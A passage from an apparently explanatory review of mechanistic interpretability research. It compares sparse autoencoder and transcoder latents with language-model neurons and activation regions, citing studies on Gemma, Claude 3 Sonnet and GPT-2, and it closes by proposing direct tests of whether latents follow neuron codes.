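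The pair in the table is also active throughout an infinite strip, which includes the point (50, −50), far from any data. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, called approximation, which can also count errors in regions without data. For a smooth, rounded region in r dimensions, the error of the best group of m latents shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of latents divides this bound by four in two dimensions, but halving it in 16 dimensions takes about 181 times as many latents.

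### Clusters, photographs and reviews

The theorems establish which latents could exist, but training may not find them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on eight separate clusters in the plane. For each cluster, they ranked the latents by individual F1 and intersected the best two, the best three and so on. In a ReLU autoencoder with nine latents active on average, F1 for a surrounded cluster rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. In a TopK autoencoder with seven active latents, it rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. They report the best results from ten training runs because the theorems concern what is possible.

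One boundary is enough to separate a cluster at the edge, and in some autoencoders a single ReLU latent isolated it perfectly. But with nine active latents, the best single latent scored 0.475, while three together scored 0.996. A concept may therefore need several latents only because training did not produce a single latent that isolates it.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ten classes of photographs from the Imagenette dataset and on sentences from one- to five-star Yelp reviews. The autoencoders reconstructed 768-dimensional image embeddings and 1,536-dimensional sentence embeddings. In one comparison, five ReLU latents raised F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, and three raised it for one-star sentences from 0.541 to 0.590. Across all settings, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with several latents. This count slightly favors groups because it uses the best test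 score across up to 20 group sizes, only one of which is a single latent.

In the sparsest autoencoders, F1 typically fell as latents were added to the intersection, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated them all. With more active latents per input (higher L0), the latents were broader, and intersecting them removed more mistakes than correct matches. The best number of latents to intersect therefore tended to increase with L0.

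For 12 of the 15 concepts, however, a single TopK latent scored best. A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the other latents add boundaries to the region where it is active. A concept can therefore have its own latent and still depend on many directions.

A group of latents can also partly replace a missing latent. When the training data included tench photos, one TopK latent detected tench with an F1 of 0.98. After training without tench photos, the best combination of TopK latents still reached 0.80. With ReLU, the best F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the photos that the ReLU group picked out, 94% did show a tench, but the group found only 61% of all the tench photos.

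### Letters in a language model

Zhang and colleagues then examined 36 published autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, half of them ReLU and half TopK. The inputs were about 169,000 tokens made of English letters, and the concepts were their first letters. For each letter, they chose the latent with the fewest activations overall among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They call the set of tokens that activate this latent the letter's node.

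Only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs had a node that matched the letter, meaning that at least 70% of the node's tokens also began with it. In 55% of pairs, the node contained nearly all the tokens that begin with the letter but was 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens with the letter in second place were especially common among the extra tokens, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that these latents detect something like "the letter near the start". A latent that looks polysemantic may therefore have a single meaning that people have no word for.

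Intersections did not recover the letters either. Requiring all the latents that covered a letter to be active together usually excluded many of the letter's own tokens. If ten latents each miss a different 5% of a letter's tokens, only half of those tokens activate all ten. A more careful method started with the latent that best represented the letter and added up to four others, each chosen to improve F1 the most. In five autoencoders, this raised the average F1 by only 0.01 to 0.11. Results were no better for two-letter beginnings such as "st", where a group reached an F1 above 0.7 in 1.3% of cases and a single latent did in 0.3%.

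Results were better for some combined concepts, such as "has a leading space and a capital letter". No single latent reached an F1 of 0.7 for this concept, but the intersection of the two nodes did in 36% of the autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues also tested 120 pairs of latents that were active together much more often than chance. For each pair, a language model wrote a short rule describing the tokens that activated both latents. The rule identified new examples with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For tokens that activated only one latent of a pair, the rules worked in just 1 to 4% of cases. In one pair, one latent responded to names from the ancient world and the other to words for outdated things, and both activated on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity".

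Zhang and colleagues also question the usual account of feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. They found 7,067 latents that did this to a letter's main latent, and none was nested inside it, even when nesting required only 70% of the tokens to overlap. This is partly true by definition, since absorption means that the general latent is off where the specific one is on. However, about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter, which is more informative. In one autoencoder, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s". A latent for the sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them, but it also responded to "isStatic" and "RestController", which don't start with "s", so the two concepts overlap without either containing the other.

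These relations change with the number of active latents (L0). In the largest TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 40, the main latent for a letter was active in 41% of the cases where a more specific latent was active. This share rose to 91% at an L0 of 160 and 99% at 640, but at 640 the main latent was typically active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine different letters. Whether a concept appears to have its own latent therefore depends partly on the L0 that the researcher chooses.

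### Allowed and forbidden codes

Requiring a group of latents to be active together specifies only which latents are on. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) also uses the units that are off, and it works with a network's own neurons instead of latents. For each class, it divides the conceivable activation patterns into allowed codes, which at least one input of the class produces, and forbidden codes, which no input of the class produces.

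Their small example computes XOR. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, a hidden neuron x₃ that computes OR and another, x₄, that computes AND:

| Input | XOR | Code x₁x₂x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0000 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1010 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0110 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1111 |

The class "true" has two allowed codes, 1010 and 0110, and the other 14 are forbidden. Polynomials can summarize this, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Three polynomials are zero on both allowed codes. x₄ is zero when the AND neuron is off, 1 − x₃ is zero when the OR neuron is on, and 1 − x₁ − x₂ is zero when exactly one input is on. Every forbidden code makes at least one of these polynomials nonzero. The set of all polynomials that are zero on every allowed code is the neural ideal of the class, which Yerrapati and colleagues take from mathematical neuroscience.

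They state that a network assigns an input to a class exactly when every polynomial in the class's ideal is zero on the input's code. Their proof assumes that no two classes share a code. This assumption can be false because a network's answer can change within a single activation region.

It is also hard to know which codes are allowed in larger networks. Yerrapati and colleagues collect them from training examples and prove that the ideal stops changing once there are enough examples, but they do not say how many are enough. Their network for handwritten digits has 80 hidden neurons, so there are about 10²⁴ conceivable codes. In experiments by He and colleagues, almost every training image had its own code, so a new image could easily have one that the method forbids for every class. In that case, the ideal mostly records the training set. For the digits, Yerrapati and colleagues interpret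 each neuron by averaging the images that activate it, without using the ideals.

### Could a better dictionary supply the missing direction?

Each concept could still have one direction if these failures come from the dictionary. The evidence supports this for the letters and photographs. A linear classifier trained on Gemma's activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so directions for the letters exist even though the latents rarely match them. On Imagenette, linear classifiers reached an average F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison favors the classifiers, which learned from the labels and were scored on their own training data, but it still shows that one flat boundary per class is nearly enough to separate the classes.

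High dimensions make this less surprising. In the plane, three clusters can surround a fourth, but in 768 dimensions it takes at least 769 points to surround another. The centers of ten classes will usually form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and no corner lies inside the convex hull of the others. Classes can still overlap because they are not single points, but the drawings in the plane probably exaggerate how often one concept surrounds another.

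Autoencoder training rewards sparse reconstruction, which does not require latents to match these boundaries. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that can be broken down into others. Compared with ordinary training at the same L0, the new latents were active together less often and got higher automated interpretability scores, but the reconstruction error was 9.3% larger. This suggests that training can produce simpler latents if some reconstruction accuracy is given up, but not that those latents would match a particular list of human concepts.

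Some concepts need two boundaries, however good the dictionary is. Among ratings from one to five stars, linear classifiers made the most errors on four stars and the fewest on one star. If sentiment varies along one direction, four-star sentences lie between three-star and five-star sentences, so one threshold cannot separate them from both. A single sentiment latent could still identify them by whether its magnitude falls between a lower and an upper limit. Geometry is probably only part of the difficulty, because each sentence is labeled with the rating of its whole review, even if the sentence itself expresses a different sentiment.

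*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) combines the two views, without an autoencoder, by giving each attribute a direction and defining a concept as an intersection of attributes. On this account, "bird" is the region where "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. Xiong took words from WordNet, a lexical database, used GPT-4o to label their attributes, and fitted a direction and a threshold for each attribute. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 was 82.5% for attributes of animals and 71.5% for attributes of events, compared with 45 to 49% for random directions.

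This is good evidence for the attributes but weaker evidence for their intersections, because any directions with thresholds, even random ones, produce a hierarchy of intersections. Xiong tests whether one concept includes another by comparing graded attribute scores, not by checking which words lie in the intersection. The results can also look more like similarity than logical intersection. The intersection of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only animals that are both, but the top results include "pony", "stallion" and "foal".

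### Matches by luck

A set of 1,000 latents contains about 167 million groups of up to three, so counting intersections as concepts makes it much easier to find a match for a meaningless label. Suppose each latent has a 50% chance of being on for each of 20 inputs, and someone labels three of those inputs arbitrarily. The chance that at least one latent is on for exactly those three inputs is about one in a thousand, but there should be about 33,500 groups of three latents that are all on together for exactly those inputs.

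Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by testing groups on new data and adding latents in order of their individual scores instead of searching all groups. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by matching latents of trained and untrained image autoencoders to labels for birds' features and for objects in everyday scenes. Even untrained autoencoders matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so the researchers subtracted the untrained score from the trained one.

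The groups treat a concept as present if at least one latent in the group is active. This rule suits a concept split across several latents, while an intersection suits a concept surrounded by others. After the correction, groups of up to three latents still matched the labels better than single latents did. On the bird labels, both the groups and the single latents did much worse than a linear classifier.

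Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the matched latents responded to the concepts themselves. They used an image generator to change one property of a photo, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the latents that had been matched to each property switched on or off as expected. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero. In TopK autoencoders for the image model CLIP, the match with bird labels improved as the number of latents increased to 2,048, but the score on edited photos peaked with far fewer latents and then fell sharply. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Zhang and colleagues' F1 scores come from unedited photos and texts, so some of their groups may also detect a concept's usual surroundings.

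## Dispute: do autoencoder latents follow the regions of real language models?

A latent can match a concept and still switch on at a point where the network's activation pattern doesn't change. Testing whether latents follow a network's activation regions requires comparing the two sets of boundaries. This is difficult in current language models because most use GELU or gated activations instead of ReLU, so their regions have no exact boundaries. Autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activation vectors with few latents, and this training doesn't push their boundaries towards those of the layers that take the vectors as input.

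### Soft codes

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, worked out what replaces the on/off code when the activation function is smooth. A ReLU neuron with the input u = w·x + b outputs the larger of two affine functions, u and 0. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat the choice between these functions as a guess about where x came from. Suppose x comes from one of two round Gaussian clouds, one centered at the origin and the other at w, and the bias reflects how common each cloud is. The neuron is on when the cloud at w is the likelier source. Its bit records the guess but not the confidence, which depends on how far x is from the boundary.

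A soft code replaces the bit with the probability of the cloud at w,

p = eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1).

The neuron then mixes its two affine functions in these proportions and outputs p·u + (1 − p)·0 = p·u, which is the SiLU function.

| u | Bit | Soft code p | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 4 | 3.93 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.07 |

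The soft code is nearly binary far from the boundary. Near the boundary, the bit switches from 1 to 0 even though the neuron's output barely changes. Balestriero and Baraniuk's theory also includes a softness parameter, which gives ReLU at one end, the linear function u/2 at the other and SiLU halfway. GELU has the same form as SiLU, but its p is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u.

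Regions were attractive because the code inside a ReLU region is constant and determines the layer's slope exactly. A smooth layer lacks this property. Its soft code changes whenever x does, and p is not the slope either. At u = 2, p is 0.88 but the slope of SiLU is 1.09, because p also rises with u. The soft code also contains the magnitude, since p = 0.9 only when u = ln 9, or about 2.2. To get a code separate from the magnitudes, a researcher has to round p to 0 or 1, as Göring and colleagues did when they classified images from the signs of smooth neurons.

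### What the sign of a gate shows

A gated neuron takes two readings of its input, g = w_gate·x and u = w_in·x, and outputs SiLU(g)·u or GELU(g)·u. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe how the signs of the two readings combine. With SiLU, for example:

| Gate reading g | Input reading u | SiLU(g) | Neuron's output |
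|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The gate is open when g is positive, and the sign of u then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. A slightly negative g lets some of the signal through with its sign reversed, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this matters.

The size of the gate value matters too. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values made trained models worse. However, models trained from the start with a gate function that rises to a peak and then falls performed within about 0.1% of ordinary ones, so networks can adapt to either shape. These models had only 9 and 30 million parameters.

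Even with a ReLU as the gate function, each region would have a single quadratic map rather than an affine one, because wherever the gate is open the neuron would output g·u, the product of two linear functions. This would be much like the bilinear layers that Sharkey proposed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use a different on/off code for gated layers. A strongly active neuron outputs roughly g·u, whose gradient is u·w_gate + g·w_in. If g and u are similar in size, the output depends mainly on the direction w_in + w_gate when u is positive and w_in − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and count a unit as on if it is among the 50 or so most active in its layer.

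### Latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of latents with neurons, found little in common between them. The team trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. They took a random sample of latents from an autoencoder with about a million latents and correlated each one's activations with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected some of the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The neurons were much less interpretable than the latents.

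This is good evidence that most latents are not copies of single neurons. It is much weaker evidence about regions, which depend on many neurons together. Suppose two neurons are each on for 5% of tokens, independently, and a latent is on exactly when both are. The two neurons' on/off states together determine whether the latent is on, but its correlation with either state is only 0.22. Templeton and colleagues also compared the latents only with neurons earlier in the network than the autoencoder, while the boundaries that divide the space of residual stream vectors belong to neurons in later layers.

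### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this mismatch because it learns to predict a feedforward block's output from its input. The loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is the squared error of this prediction plus an L1 penalty on the latents. The latents replace the block's neurons, and each one receives the same input and adds a multiple of its own vector to the same output. In Gemma 3 4B, one published transcoder replaces a layer of 10,240 neurons with 262,000 latents, and an average of 47 are active per token.

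Training a transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input, helps to recover neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this on a model in which only a few neurons per block are active, so the correct vectors are known in advance. The average cosine similarity to these vectors was 53% higher for the transcoder's latents than for those of an autoencoder trained on the block's output.

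But a transcoder can also produce the right outputs with the wrong regions. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these neurons. When a single input, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent for that one input, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three.

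In a simplified version, the new latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to all three outputs. At (1, 1, 1), the latent and the network both give (1, 1, 1). At (1.1, 1, 1), the network gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the latent gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The latent also switches on between (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1), although no neuron changes state there.

Olah detects such cases with the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the linear part of the affine map in the current region, so comparing Jacobians compares regional maps. One measure is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors. In the simplified example it is 0.58, although the outputs at (1, 1, 1) are identical. In Olah's experiment, penalizing differences between the Jacobians removed the unwanted latent. Olah calls these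 results very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because superposition probably adds many small slopes that aren't worth modeling.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison in language models. They looked for transcoder latents whose read-off vector and dictionary direction both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 9% of a transcoder's latents met this standard, but they accounted for 64% of all latent activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model, these shares were 37% and 83%. Matching latents were rare in early layers.

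Counting latents instead of activations may explain part of the contrast with Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues sampled latents regardless of how often they were active. When latents are counted this way in Gemma 3 4B, 91% of them have no matching neuron either. But the studies also differ in the model, the place in the network and the measure of similarity.

By the θ/π formula, two hyperplanes through the origin at an angle of 53° (a cosine of 0.6) would disagree on about 30% of random vectors. The agreement was much better on real text, where the neuron's activation predicted whether the matching latent was on with a median AUC of at least 0.977. (AUC is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent is on than on one where it is off.) But the latents were on only about a third as often as their neurons, so even a closely matched latent does not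 switch at the neuron's threshold.

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with that of the real block. The matching latents alone reached the same similarity, while the rest reached about 0.05. Sparsity limits how high this similarity can be. If all 10,240 neurons contributed slopes of equal size in perpendicular directions, 64 of them could reach only √(64/10,240), or 0.08. In late layers, the block's own most active neurons, with the others set to zero, matched the full Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

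The remaining latents also depend more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million latents, about 22,000 recurred in both members of a pair. That is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron once for each sign. Roughly half of the recurring latents matched a neuron.

Some of the other latents deserve to be taken seriously. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the text that most strongly activated the latent chosen for the phrase contained that phrase. This was true for almost none of the phrases when they used neurons instead. Gemma 3 4B also had no neuron for "red" and instead activated three polysemantic neurons. The transcoder had clearer latents for "red", each a mixture of two to four neurons. Such a latent may respond to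 a pattern of neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these concepts.

### Replacing the whole model

When transcoders replace the feedforward blocks in every layer, the errors from each layer add up. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's feedforward block and every later one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when such a transcoder supplied all of a model's feedforward outputs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a set of test prompts.

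Researchers usually study a less strict version, which keeps the original attention patterns and adds a correction at each layer. This version matches the model exactly on the prompt being studied, but Shi and colleagues point out that the corrections make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the latents follow the model's regions.

Latents that skip layers can also hide intermediate steps. In a toy model with known Boolean circuits, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that has the same behavior. If A turns on B and B turns on C, a latent for A can write C directly, and the explanation then omits the gate at B.

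### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues describe stable regions, within which a model's output is nearly constant. These regions are a coarser standard for comparison and appear to be much larger than activation regions. The count of sign changes probably understates the difference, because it covers only the 4,864 gates of the last layer.

It is less certain that stable regions correspond to meanings. Among random pairs of prompts, those with the smoothest change in output consistently ended in the same token, such as "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", even though their meanings were unrelated. Pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues changed the activations after the first layer, where the vector probably still depends mostly on the last token. After the seventh layer of a larger model, the jumps were smoother but still visible.

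Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether latents are enough to rebuild such regions. In real activation vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small, they replaced each active latent with another that was active about equally often, and kept the magnitudes. A second kind of synthetic vector also roughly preserved the angles between the strongest latent's direction and the others. For comparison, they drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

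They then moved away from each vector in small steps and recorded how soon the final layer's activations changed by a fixed amount. Real vectors had the widest plateaus, where the output changed little. Synthetic vectors with matched angles had plateaus no wider than those of random vectors, and synthetic vectors without matched angles had narrower ones. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Giving a vector a plausible number of latents with plausible strengths is therefore not enough to put it inside a stable region.

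Synthetic vectors behaved more like real ones when used as targets. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real vector towards another, the output changed most sharply after 41 steps on average, compared with 52 steps towards random vectors, 50 towards synthetic vectors without matched angles and 43 towards synthetic vectors with matched angles. Part of the matched vectors' advantage came from distance, because they were closer to the starting points. Most of the advantage disappeared when every path had the same number of steps regardless of its length.

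The missing plateaus are evidence against the idea that the model corrects errors in each latent separately, since any combination of latents should then have a plateau. They are weaker evidence against latents in general. The method gave each new latent the strength of the one it replaced, which may be unusual for the new latent, and it ignored which latents normally occur together. The experiment also covered only one layer of one small model.

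### Regions made from data

Shafran and colleagues define their Gaussian clouds by where activation vectors cluster, without reference to neurons or outputs. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the word "in", and others covered a broad theme. In Gemma, most clouds in larger mixtures were narrow, while in Llama most remained broad.

They also tested using these clouds to steer the models. Starting from the prompt "I think that", they moved the activation vector partway towards a cloud's center and had another model rate the continuation for fluency and for the intended concept. For autoencoder latents, they added a multiple of the latent's direction instead. The clouds' median score was about twice the latents' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the clouds did badly in one of Llama's layers. Ordinary prompting worked better than either method.

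So a position can be a better target than a direction, but the method doesn't tie the clouds to the model's own boundaries, and clusters of vectors may not coincide with stable regions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in several other model families but name Gemma as a notable exception. Shafran and colleagues' clouds nevertheless worked well on Gemma. This only hints that clusters and stable regions differ, because the two studies may have used different versions of Gemma.

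### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared the pattern of active neurons in a language model with the pattern of active autoencoder latents on the same inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest, but they match units one at a time and don't establish how sets of neurons that are active together determine a latent's state.

A direct test would record, for many tokens, the vector entering a feedforward block, the states of the block's neurons, and the set of active latents. A model with ReLU neurons would be best because each neuron is exactly on or off. In a gated model, the test would have to use the signs of the gate and input readings instead.

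The simplest test is whether tokens with similar neuron codes also activate similar sets of latents. A high correlation alone would prove little, because even the codes of two unrelated random layers correlate, since both depend on the angles between the input vectors. The test would therefore need to compare pairs of tokens whose vectors are separated by the same angle and distance.

A more informative test would be to move between two vectors in small steps and record where latents and neurons switch on or off. If latents follow regions, they should switch where the block's Jacobian changes most. Latents with shifted thresholds would be a baseline, because their boundaries have the same directions but different positions.

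Researchers could also predict each neuron's bit from the set of active latents, then check how much adding the latents' magnitudes improves the prediction. For example, if a neuron's bit depends on which of two active features is stronger, predicting it requires the magnitudes. Repeating these measurements on a model with random weights would show how much of any agreement comes from training.
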